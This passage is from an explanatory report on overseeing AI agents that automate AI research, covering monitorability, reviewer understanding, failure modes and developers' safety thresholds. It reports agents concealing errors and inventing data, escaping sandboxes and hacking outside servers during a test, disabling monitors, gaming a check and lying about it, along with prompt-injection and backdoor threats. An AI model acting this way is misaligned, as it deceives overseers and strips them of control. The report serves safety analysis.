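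Tests by the UK's AISI support the last two reasons. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives some of the figures. Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models managed only six-minute problems. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when AISI told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often models do this without being told to.

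AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. A research project requires much more thinking than forty minutes of competition maths, so agents probably still have to write down most of their reasoning on long tasks. Pachocki hopes to improve monitoring by combining written reasoning with signals from inside the model's network. Lermen worries that automated research could make monitoring harder. Researchers have already built experimental models that reason in strings of numbers instead of words, and an agent assigned to make models more efficient might adopt such a design.

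Even perfect monitoring of this kind would not restore people's understanding of the research. It is good at catching an agent that plans to cheat, but an agent that makes an honest mistake has no bad intentions to detect. If the agent mistakenly believes that its training data has no side effects, its reasoning will look fine.

### Is approval without understanding empty?

Bodkin and colleagues call approval of AI-written work "meaningless" if the reviewer doesn't understand the work. They argue that approval should make faults less likely, and that it can do so only if the reviewer would reject at least some faulty work.

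Suppose 2% of an agent's changes contain a serious fault. If reviewers understand the changes, approve all the sound ones and catch 80% of the faulty ones, about 0.4% of the approved changes are faulty. If reviewers understand nothing and approve everything, the figure stays at 2%. If they understand the changes but read only 3% of them and approve the rest unread, it is about 1.95%. In all three cases, the developer can say that a person approved every change. A benefit-risk assessment that assumed approval always cuts the risk to a fifth would underestimate it about fivefold in the last two cases.

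Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, try to say how much understanding is enough. They define a "cognitive integrity threshold" as the least understanding with which a person in a particular role can still exercise meaningful oversight. It has three parts, and strength in one can't make up for the lack of another. In the chatbot example, the responsible researcher would need to be able to:

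- find flaws in the agent's work, such as test conversations that have slipped into the training data;
- work out what the agent did and why when something goes wrong, without relying on a summary from AI;
- recognise when the work should stop, for instance because the agent now wants to change the safety training too.

Below the threshold, people still approve the work but can no longer govern it. Lin and colleagues call this "empty oversight" and say responsibility should then pass to whoever designed the job that way. Otherwise, the person overseeing the work is mainly there to take the blame.

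People can meet the threshold without being able to do all the work by hand. A programmer can forget a language's exact syntax, for example, but must still know what the code assumes and how it might fail. Lin and colleagues would test people's understanding while they work without AI help, perhaps by planting a bug and asking them to diagnose it. One of their warning signs is that people respond to every failure by handing the problem back to the AI. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers who relied on the assistant in a similar way had the lowest quiz scores, though there were only four of them.

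People can ask the agent for an explanation, but Lin and colleagues argue that reading a rationale is not the same as being able to work it out under pressure. Longer explanations may not help either. According to *Human-controllable AI* (2025), too much explanation can lead people to give up on understanding a system and follow its advice blindly.

Lin and colleagues argue that oversight often collapses suddenly once understanding falls below a threshold, but they don't measure where that threshold is for any job. They are also unclear about how much of the reasoning people must be able to reconstruct. They say at one point that the threshold does not require full reconstruction, and at another that oversight depends on people being able to replicate the reasoning. A developer that adopted the idea would have to settle this for each role.

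The argument about empty approval shows that a reviewer must be able to tell good work from bad, but understanding the work may not be the only way to do that. If a test catches 80% of the faulty changes, a reviewer who follows its results reduces the risk as much as one who catches the same share by understanding the code.

### When a check can replace understanding

Mathematics provides the clearest case. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that if every whole number from 1 to 7,825 is coloured red or blue, some three numbers of the same colour must satisfy a² + b² = c², as 3, 4 and 5 do. The proof took up about 200 terabytes, far more than anyone could read, but a computer program checked it. Mathematicians can accept the result without following the proof, as long as they understand the claim and have good reason to trust the checker.

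In AI research, it can be difficult to understand what a result claims. An agent might prove that a monitor catches every forbidden action, but define "forbidden" so narrowly that the proof is useless. A proof checker would accept this proof, because it can only confirm that the conclusion follows from the definitions. Proof checkers also don't help with most AI research, which doesn't produce proofs.

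A more typical result is a training change that works for unknown reasons. AI researchers have used such changes for years. In 2020 Noam Shazeer, then at Google, found that several new versions of a language model component worked better than the standard one, and he jokingly credited their success to "divine benevolence". Pachocki says even OpenAI's large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company. If developers could use only methods they fully understood, they would have to abandon most of modern AI.

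Bodkin and colleagues accept this, and do not expect researchers to explain why a model behaves as it does when nobody in the field can. But Shazeer knew what had changed, could describe it in a line of mathematics, and could easily undo it. When an agent selects a million conversations by a method that nobody has examined, people may not know even that much. They could tell from a higher score that the chatbot remembers early instructions better, but not what else it learned from the conversations.

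Large human projects seem to pose a harder problem for the argument. In 2015 the two biggest experiments at CERN, the European physics laboratory, published a joint measurement of the Higgs boson's mass in a paper with more than 5,000 authors. Surely none of them understood every part of both detectors. If physicists can approve a result like that, it seems unfair to demand more of AI developers.

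At CERN, though, somebody understood each important part and could answer questions about it. Separate teams had also built the two detectors to different designs, so the agreement between the detectors' results was good evidence. The example shows that no single person has to understand everything. Bodkin and colleagues likewise ask only that some responsible person understand each key aspect. But the example doesn't show that a project is safe when it has important parts that nobody understands.

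If the agent understands those parts, people can ask it questions as they would ask a colleague. This may work well for agents with a long record of reliable answers, but an agent's own explanation can't settle whether people should trust it. Asking more copies of the same model adds less than asking more physicists, because the copies are likely to share the same blind spots.

How far a check can stand in for understanding therefore depends on what the developer wants to know:

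| Result | What a check can establish | What people still need to understand |
|---|---|---|
| A computer-checked proof | The conclusion follows from the assumptions | Whether the assumptions and definitions fit the real problem |
| Faster code for an existing calculation | The old and new code agree on the inputs tested | Which unusual inputs could still cause trouble |
| New training data that raises a score | The improvement is bigger than chance would produce | What the test leaves out, and how to undo the change |
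| Evidence that a model is not deceiving people | Little, if the model can recognise the test | The method, the evidence and the ways both could mislead |

People can place more trust in a check when the agent can't tamper with it or retry until it passes by luck. How soon they would discover a mistake and whether they could reverse it also matter. A team could reasonably let an agent choose training data for a small, isolated model based on a test score, because the worst likely outcome is a wasted experiment. Before the same data goes into a model that will help build its successors, someone on the team should be able to explain how the agent chose it.

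## What could go wrong when oversight fails

To estimate the chance of serious harm, an assessor needs to know which harms could arise from ordinary research and how. Agents can make honest mistakes, cheat, exceed their authority, pass unwanted traits to later models, or give an attacker a way into the company. Research can also move so fast that people find these problems too late.

### Honest errors

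In the chatbot example, the new training data also accidentally taught the chatbot to obey instructions the user had withdrawn. Suppose the company uses that data in its next big model and then builds new research agents from the model. A researcher asks one of them to delete some old results, then cancels the request, and the agent deletes them anyway. By then the mistake is months old, and few people would think to look for the cause in the old training data.

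An assessor can estimate how often such errors get through by breaking the process into steps. Suppose, using invented numbers, that agents make 6,000 changes a week, 1 in 1,000 contains a fault, and 1 in 50 of those faults would do serious harm in a finished model. If reviewers catch 80% of the faults, about 1.2 serious ones get through each year. If they read only 3% of the changes that carefully and approve the rest unread, about 6 get through.

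A developer can measure the catch rate by planting faults and counting how many the reviewers find. The measured rate will be too high if the most harmful faults are harder to spot than the planted ones.

### Cheating and false reports

An agent that can't stop the chatbot from forgetting might add the test conversations to the training data and report success. The company would then adopt useless data and perhaps abandon a better idea. A false result about safety would be worse, since the company might rely on a monitor that doesn't work.

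OpenAI has found agents doing similar things. *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, while in development, wrote hidden notes reminding itself to conceal errors from users, and that some of the notes contained instructions to invent missing data. *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that another model put one of its own documents online and then cited it as a source, and that none of the six cases had significant consequences.

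Training can make cheating more common. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to recreate a software package but copied the original and received a high reward for it. Training reinforced complex cheating of this kind, which became more frequent during one training run. If research agents write the tasks and grading programs for later agents, the later agents could learn to cheat through any loophole left open.

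### Agents that exceed their authority

An agent can also do good research and then use the results in a way nobody allowed. An OpenAI model working on NanoGPT, a public project for training a small language model, found a better schedule for adjusting the size of the training steps. It was told to post the results only to the company's Slack, but NanoGPT's rules asked contributors to publish on GitHub. The model spent an hour getting around restrictions on outside access and then published there. thezvi's *openai shares some alignment problems* quotes OpenAI's observation that earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions. The leak seems to have done little damage, but an agent could publish a trade secret or a dangerous discovery in the same way.

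The Hugging Face incident in July 2026 was much more serious. OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a difficult test of hacking ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they shared information on an improvised message board, reached the internet and searched other companies' systems for answers. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

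The agents did all this to pass a test. The 198 tasks (out of 898) that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most agents had already found the correct answer by cheating, so much of the intrusion could not have improved their scores. They kept going because they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found the answer. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

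OpenAI had chances to notice earlier. One of its teams saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know about the board or understand its importance. The monitors that read agents' reasoning were not running on these tests. OpenAI later found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Instead, OpenAI found out after the break-in, though accounts differ on how. The company says its own security alert on July 19 led it to the agents, whereas Martin reports that it learned of the hack from Hugging Face.

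The incident shows that agents can work together to do something harmful that no person told them to do, and that a leading developer can miss it. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* reports that Anthropic's models also hacked into three organisations during testing, so the problem is not limited to one company.

It is much weaker evidence about how often research agents would behave this way. The model's task in the test was to hack, and OpenAI had left out many of its usual safeguards. In later tests, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in some cases when it ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. But research agents also work for long periods on problems that may have no solution, and OpenAI considers persistence on such problems one of the causes of the behavior.

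### The October monitoring cases

On October 20, 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases that are closer to everyday research work. On October 3, an agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol was repairing an internal system for testing models. Someone had told it not to send messages while it searched the company's Slack. It decided that this instruction also covered automatic alerts to the security team, and turned them off. The monitor kept recording misbehaviour but no longer alerted the people who were supposed to respond.

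In the second case, on October 6, an agent based on GPT-6 Astra was changing a program to match a reference version. The reference version had no safety monitor, so the agent removed the program's monitor. It did so despite an earlier instruction not to disable monitoring even temporarily, according to the Arabic news site Arab48 (2026). It also replaced a test that checked for the monitor with one that required the monitor to be absent. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, the agent said no.

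Some headlines, such as The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), made this sound worse than it was. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, explained that the agents had weakened monitoring in the code they were editing, not the monitoring of their own behaviour, which would be much harder to disable. He added that OpenAI had never seen a model remove monitoring while stating an intention to act against people's goals, but he was still worried by how readily models make such changes.

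OpenAI suggests the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents were too intent on finishing the job, but says it has no satisfying explanation yet. Gulf News' *OpenAI reveals how its own AI agents bypassed safety monitoring* points out that nothing so far establishes that either agent deliberately deceived anyone or tried to evade oversight.

The benign reading fits the first case better than the second, where the agent overrode an explicit instruction and then gave a false answer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that OpenAI is now testing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring and look for reasons to justify doing so. One useful experiment would be to repeat the October 6 job many times, with a different feature missing from the reference version each time. An agent that is merely over-persistent should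 remove a monitor about as often as it removes any other feature the user wanted to keep. If it removes monitors more often, the benign reading is probably wrong.

The security team lost its alerts whatever the agent's motive was. In a benefit-risk assessment, the motive matters more for predicting what will happen next. An over-persistent agent might respond well to clearer instructions, while an agent that avoids oversight might learn to do so less visibly.

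### Traits that pass to later models

Developers often train models on text that other models wrote. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that this can pass a trait from one model to the other even when the text is unrelated to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything other than properly formatted numbers. They then train a "student" model on the remaining answers, without mentioning cats, and ask the student for its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found that students could inherit the teacher's favourite. The effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and appeared for four animals in Qwen, a smaller open model.

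A love of cats is harmless, but Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) note in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* that misaligned behaviour was also passed on in earlier experiments. Suppose the agent working on the chatbot writes new practice conversations instead of selecting old ones, and has an undetected habit of hiding its mistakes. The chatbot might acquire the habit from conversations about cooking and travel, even if people read every conversation and found nothing wrong.

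Later experiments give reasons both for and against worrying about this. Gisler and colleagues took a teacher model that preferred a particular animal, had it paraphrase ordinary text, and strictly filtered out any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Training student models on the remaining paraphrases still raised their preference for the animal by up to 19 percentage points. The effect persisted even when the text contradicted the preference.

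But Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small addition to a model and leaving the rest unchanged, but disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the instructions at the start of a conversation. In one experiment, 98% of the student's answers mentioned wolves when the test used the same instructions as training, but only 13% did when it used none.

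The effect also depends on whether the teacher and student come from the same original model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that it is most consistent when they do, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says that it does not occur when they come from different ones. A developer could therefore reduce the risk by having an unrelated model write the training data, though that model may be a worse writer.

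*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) investigates whether a teacher model with one trait can give its student a different trait, and finds that similar traits tend to appear together early in training. A developer that tests a new model only for its teacher's known faults might therefore miss related ones. Nobody yet knows whether traits persist when each student goes on to teach the next model, the question that matters most for recursive self-improvement.

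### Theft and tampering

Sarma and colleagues treat research agents' insider access as a current security problem because companies already use such agents. For example, an attacker could hide instructions on a website where the agent looks for training conversations. The agent might then send out a copy of an unreleased model, which a criminal or foreign government could use without the company's safeguards. Or it might slip a few documents into the training data that make the next model behave differently when a certain phrase appears in its input. Tampering could do more lasting damage than theft, because the company would keep using the altered model and might train later models on its output.

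A misaligned agent might cause harm without an attacker's involvement. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, warn that misaligned AI systems could "poison" the development of their successors if oversight is too weak. In July, agents gained administrator access at OpenAI. They were after test answers, but such sabotage would require the same kind of step.

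### The risk of pace

All of these problems become harder to manage if research speeds up, because faults take time to show. Suppose people typically notice a fault after six months of use, and the company builds a new model every four months. It will have built one successor on the faulty model by then. If models arrive ten times as fast, it will have built about fifteen.

Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that capabilities could outpace safety research, institutions, and deliberation inside the company. Chan and colleagues expect the worst mismatches where defence depends on physical work. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas someone has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. Chan and colleagues also worry that a company or government that pulled far ahead could escape the checks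 that other institutions place on it.

Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought estimates that AI capabilities could leap a thousandfold in a single year, according to Transformer's 2025 article *When AI starts writing itself*. He reasons that fewer than a hundred top human researchers may be behind the biggest advances, while a company with AI of the same quality could run thousands or millions of copies. The article does not explain how such a leap would be measured. It also cites research based on interviews with AI researchers, suggesting that progress could speed up by a factor of 2 to 20.

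Chan and colleagues give a more explicit estimate in a paper whose contributors include Pachocki of OpenAI, Clark of Anthropic, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Their calculation starts once AI does all AI research. Better software then lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which improve the software again, but each improvement is harder to find than the last.

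The outcome depends on r, the returns to research effort. Roughly, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Progress slows down if r is below 1, continues at the same rate if r is exactly 1, and accelerates if r is above 1. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would increase tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

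A simplified version of the model shows how sensitive this result is. If the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to software efficiency, then

years until the pace is ten times faster = 0.9 × r / ((r − 1) × g)

where g is the starting growth rate of efficiency. If efficiency starts out growing sixfold a year, g is about 1.8 (the natural logarithm of 6). The tenfold increase then takes about three years if r is 1.2, eighteen months if r is 1.5, and thirteen months if r is 1.9. If r is 1 or less, it never happens. The historical data behind r are thin, and they come from a period when people did the research.

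### The case for slower change

Progress could be much slower than this even if r is above 1. Agents still need chips for their experiments, and under the bottleneck formula a few tasks that resist automation could limit overall progress. Large training runs can take three months or more, which limits how quickly one generation can follow another unless developers can keep improving the same model. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on these limits mixed or indirect. In a workshop report from January 2026, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, records that some observers see AI's role in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

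Others expect rapid change and think people should slow it down. Davidson argues that "it's most important to go slowly and cautiously" when the most extreme risks emerge. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that companies slow down together to give people time to understand the new risks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Microsoft backed the idea. Other AI executives said no slowdown was needed. Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards. He also argues for training smarter models as a defence. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this argument circular because its answer to the dangers of powerful AI is more powerful AI.

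Slowing down would delay the benefits too. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could abuse the power to slow research, for instance by holding back every company except a favoured one. The case for slower change is strongest if people use the extra time to find faults and build defences, because otherwise the delay mostly postpones the same problems.

### Which harms have a measurable probability

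An assessor cannot calculate the probability of an incident from published reports alone, because the calculation also requires knowing how many tasks agents completed without incident and how many incidents nobody noticed. *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* (Kobie, 2026) reports OpenAI's caution that its reports do not show how often misalignment occurs. Delays in discovering and disclosing incidents also make recent months look safer than they were. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not discover or disclose two "critical" incidents until months later.

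Controlled tests are more useful, because the researchers know how many attempts there were. They can support a probability for some of the steps between a research task and a harm:

| Harm | What evidence can estimate | What still rests on argument |
|---|---|---|
| Honest errors | How many planted faults get past reviewers and tests | Whether real faults are harder to find, and how much damage they would do |
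| Cheating and false reports | How often monitors catch it, such as 39 times in 1,601 attempts in the experiments on small models | How much goes undetected |
| Exceeding authority | How often agents do it in a test that resembles their real work | How often they would do it with other tasks or safeguards |
| Unwanted traits | How often traits pass between small models | Whether they pass to a full-size successor and persist for generations |
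| Theft and tampering | How often a hired team of attackers succeeds | How often real attackers will try, and what they would do with their access |
| Excessive pace | How fast research is going now | Whether it will accelerate sharply, and whether institutions could cope |

The best evidence so far is on cheating in short tasks, and developers could get good figures for honest errors with fairly little effort. The rates at which agents exceed their authority apply much less well to other settings, since changing the instructions and software at OpenAI could change the rate a hundredfold.

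There is no record of people permanently losing control over AI. The incidents make some of the early steps more believable, because agents have now deceived users, coordinated without permission and broken into other companies' systems. But we can't infer from them how likely agents are to go on to do something people couldn't reverse. An assessor can estimate that probability only by judgement, and should report it separately from the rates measured in tests.

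## Thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

Nobody can calculate the chance of the worst harms, so developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a safety framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt.

To set a threshold, a developer describes how a model could cause severe harm and works out which ability the model would need. It then looks for tests of that ability and writes down what it will do if a model passes them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does this for three kinds of ability: making biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and improving AI itself. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

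Unlike a benefit-risk assessment, a threshold usually doesn't include benefits. In the worked example earlier, raising the project's benefit from 10 units to 100 made it worth running with no safeguards, but that increase would make no difference under such a threshold. Whoever chose the level presumably considered benefits, since a very low level would hold up harmless models, but they did so once, in advance, without knowing what the model would be good for.

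Deciding in advance helps because the company commits itself before it has a valuable model that it badly wants to use. However, the company sets the threshold itself, so it can also change it later.

### What each developer measures

OpenAI has two thresholds for self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level when its effect, relative to a 2024 baseline, is like giving every OpenAI researcher an excellent mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The research intern that OpenAI announced in September 2026 sounds close to this. The only safeguard the framework lists for this level is tighter security. For hacking, the High level also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. That requirement would make at least as much sense for research agents, since they do nearly all their work inside the company.

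At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be strong enough. A model reaches this level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers found this ambiguous, so Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that the threshold means doubling the pace at which AI's overall capabilities improve, not doubling researchers' productivity. The difference is large, since some of Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold productivity gain when the pace of progress had only about doubled.

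Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework has one threshold for AI that has already greatly sped up AI progress and another for AI that could replace a whole research team. Amazon's February 2025 framework has a single threshold for automated research, set at full automation. Meta's framework, also from February 2025, covers hacking and chemical and biological weapons but has no threshold for automated research.

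| Threshold | What counts | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A model helps each researcher as much as an excellent engineer would | Tighter security |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research scientist, or five times the 2024 pace for several months | A halt until OpenAI has specified strong enough safeguards |
| Anthropic | AI doubles the pace of progress | Work towards goals on a public roadmap |
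| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Tighter security, and a safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | The same, with stricter security |
| Amazon | AI can fully automate the research, development and deployment of leading models | No release without adequate safeguards |

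Some of these thresholds are based on a model's abilities, and others on how much the pace of research has already increased. Testing abilities could give a warning before research speeds up, but only if someone can design a good test for a superhuman research scientist. Measuring the pace doesn't require such a test, but it gives a warning only after the speed-up has begun.

Amazon's threshold has a different weakness. It restricts release, whereas the dangers of automated research begin with internal use.

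### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

METR's study measured almost exactly what Anthropic's threshold describes. Thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as concluding from the study and the policy that Anthropic appears to have already crossed the threshold.

METR's central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace is just short of a doubling, and its confidence interval extends well to either side, so it is unclear whether the pace has doubled. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, its contribution alone brings the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. METR also compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's baseline runs from 2018 to 2024. Adding the latest internal models raised METR's estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to thezvi. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised on November 5 to publish the company's own analysis,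 including where it stands against its policy, "in the coming weeks", ETV Bharat reports.

Crossing Anthropic's threshold would change little. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic commits to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list covering security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic can revise the list. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also promises public risk reports, with some redactions, and aims to have credible outsiders review them. None of this requires the company to slow its research. The threshold therefore gives a fairly early warning but has weak consequences. OpenAI's Critical level has a strong consequence, though it may come very late.

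### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In the first version of its policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its models became too capable for it to keep them safe (Tech Trenches, *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*). It dropped that promise in version 3.0, released on February 24, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that one company's pause would not make the world safer if the others kept going. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's policy had prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, but it had not produced agreement about how risky particular models were, and governments had acted slowly. Version 3 of the policy separates what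 Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should have to do.

thezvi accepts that it was better to withdraw the promise openly than to break it later, but argues that people had relied on it and that companies and governments will now find it harder to trust each other. The forecaster Peter Wildeford set a test for the new policy. If Anthropic doesn't follow the rules it recommends for everyone while it is ahead, its experiment in governing itself has largely failed, a view that thezvi endorses.

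OpenAI had added its own exception for competitors' releases ten months earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that under the new framework, OpenAI could release a model that posed a "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. OpenAI would first have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that it might not adopt its own measures unless other developers adopted similar ones.

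The argument from competition is much stronger for some dangers than for others. If a rival's model already helps people make a weapon, withholding a similar model achieves little. But each company that automates its research adds its own risk of losing control of its agents. If two developers each have an independent 1% chance of losing control, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%, and a pause by either would nearly halve it. A pause would make things worse only if the developer that stopped had been making the others safer, for instance by sharing better alignment methods.

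Even so, in autumn 2026 Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that no safety incident forced the delay, and that the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This shows that a company can pause without having promised to, but outsiders can no longer tell from the policy when the next pause should happen.

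### Five times the earlier pace

OpenAI's Critical level deserves a closer look, because it is one of the few thresholds for automated research that requires a halt. The second of its two tests depends on how fast research has been going. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, and a simple calculation shows how far it lags:

progress made before the sign counts = pace × time

The framework doesn't define "several months". At five times the earlier pace, OpenAI would make 15 months' worth of progress before it has to stop if the phrase means three months, or 35 months' worth if it means seven.

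This assumes that the pace jumps from normal to fivefold overnight. If it instead rose to that level over a year, growing by the same percentage each month, that year would add another two and a half years of progress. A developer whose research ran at four times the 2024 pace would never trigger this test, although it would make four years of progress every year.

The framework's example of a new generation is the step from o1 to o3, two OpenAI models that reason in writing before they answer. At the Critical pace, a step of that size would take four weeks, so seven months would allow about seven of them. Kaplan published figures in December 2026 that suggest the size of this step. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, o1 scores 142.5 and o3 scores 149, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Seven steps of 6.5 points would add more than 45 points, over twice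 the difference between GPT-4o and o3.

By the same measure, OpenAI is far below the threshold. The framework's implied pace for 2024, 6.5 points every 20 weeks, comes to about 17 points a year. OpenAI's leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, on the company's own version of the index. The two versions of the index may differ, but the Critical pace would be about 85 points a year.

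### Criticism of OpenAI's red line

In May 2026 a LessWrong post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, made a similar calculation. It took "several months" to mean six and got roughly three years of progress (the exact figure is 30 months). The post calls this estimate charitable, because research that reached five times the old pace would probably accelerate to ten or twenty times. It also dismisses the test for a superhuman research scientist, arguing that once a model does AI research better than the best people, it is too late to act on the warning.

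Its other criticisms concern measurement. OpenAI does not define a generational improvement, say how to compare one release with another, or name a test for a superhuman research scientist. Even the best-studied trend, the efficiency of pre-training algorithms, has a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months, about a threefold range. The company also decides itself whether it has reached the threshold. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, outside groups tested the model's biological and hacking abilities, but none tested self-improvement.

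The framework partly addresses the complaint about lateness. OpenAI describes the High level as an earlier milestone, by which it will need to have made significant progress on the safety research and security that the Critical level demands. This helps only if OpenAI does that work by then, and the only specific requirement at the High level is tighter security.

The LessWrong post proposes a threshold that is more concrete than OpenAI's wording but still hard to measure. Developers would halt when METR's 50% time horizon passed two months, about as long as a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading AI conference, and an independent body would decide whether a model had passed the threshold. Two months of full-time work is roughly 330 hours. METR put GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at either about 11 hours or over 270, depending on how it counted cheating. If the horizon doubles every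 three and a half months, as the post assumes, the halt is almost a year and a half away by the lower figure and about a month away by the higher one.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would change its framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) calls for a broader approach that covers all of training, but it does not mention the threshold for self-improvement.

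OpenAI's framework prescribes the same halt for hacking as for self-improvement, so the company's response to Astra's hacking abilities that month gives some idea of what a halt at the Critical level would look like. Many Astra workloads stopped, while others continued under the stricter security rules. OpenAI also began monitoring all uses of Astra that involved tools, which it estimates takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. On September 1 OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first Critical model and described the safeguards for releasing it. OpenAI treated the threshold as a reason to add safeguards quickly, with a partial pause in the meantime. Finding safeguards might take much longer for self-improvement, where the risk described in the framework is that existing oversight would no longer be enough.

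### Can anyone draw the line?

Many AI researchers worry about automated research but doubt that a fixed threshold can contain it. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven were current or former researchers at leading AI companies, and nine were academics.

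The study's summary reports that 20 of the 25 interviewees considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The detailed results do not repeat that count, but report that 18 interviews included the worry that automated research would amplify every other AI risk, and 17 the fear that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. The summary also says that 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems for themselves, whereas the results put the number at half of the 20 who gave a clear answer.

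Either way, most of the group was worried, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But the group was not a random sample. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who agreed to take part may have been more concerned about the subject than those who did not.

The participants disagreed about red lines, meaning limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. A forecaster said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it is supposed to prevent. A score on a particular test is easy to check, but a model could reach that score without being dangerous, or be dangerous without reaching it. "Autonomous self-improvement" is much closer to the worry, but nobody knows exactly what would count. One participant pointed out that even a compiler, which turns code into a running program,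 can help to improve AI.

Others doubted that anyone could enforce a limit. A researcher at a leading company called checking compliance "a nightmare", and some thought enforcement would require unjustifiable surveillance. Timing is also difficult, since a limit set too early blocks useful work and one set too late is useless. Another company researcher thought AI might pass a threshold that seems alarming today and turn out to be "not that big of a deal".

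Almost everyone favoured more transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research. Reporting avoids having to choose a line in advance, but it leaves open what to do when the reports become alarming. A fixed rule is crude, but it is obvious when somebody has broken it. A former company researcher made the best case for such a rule, calling red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

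### OpenAI's limits based on perplexity

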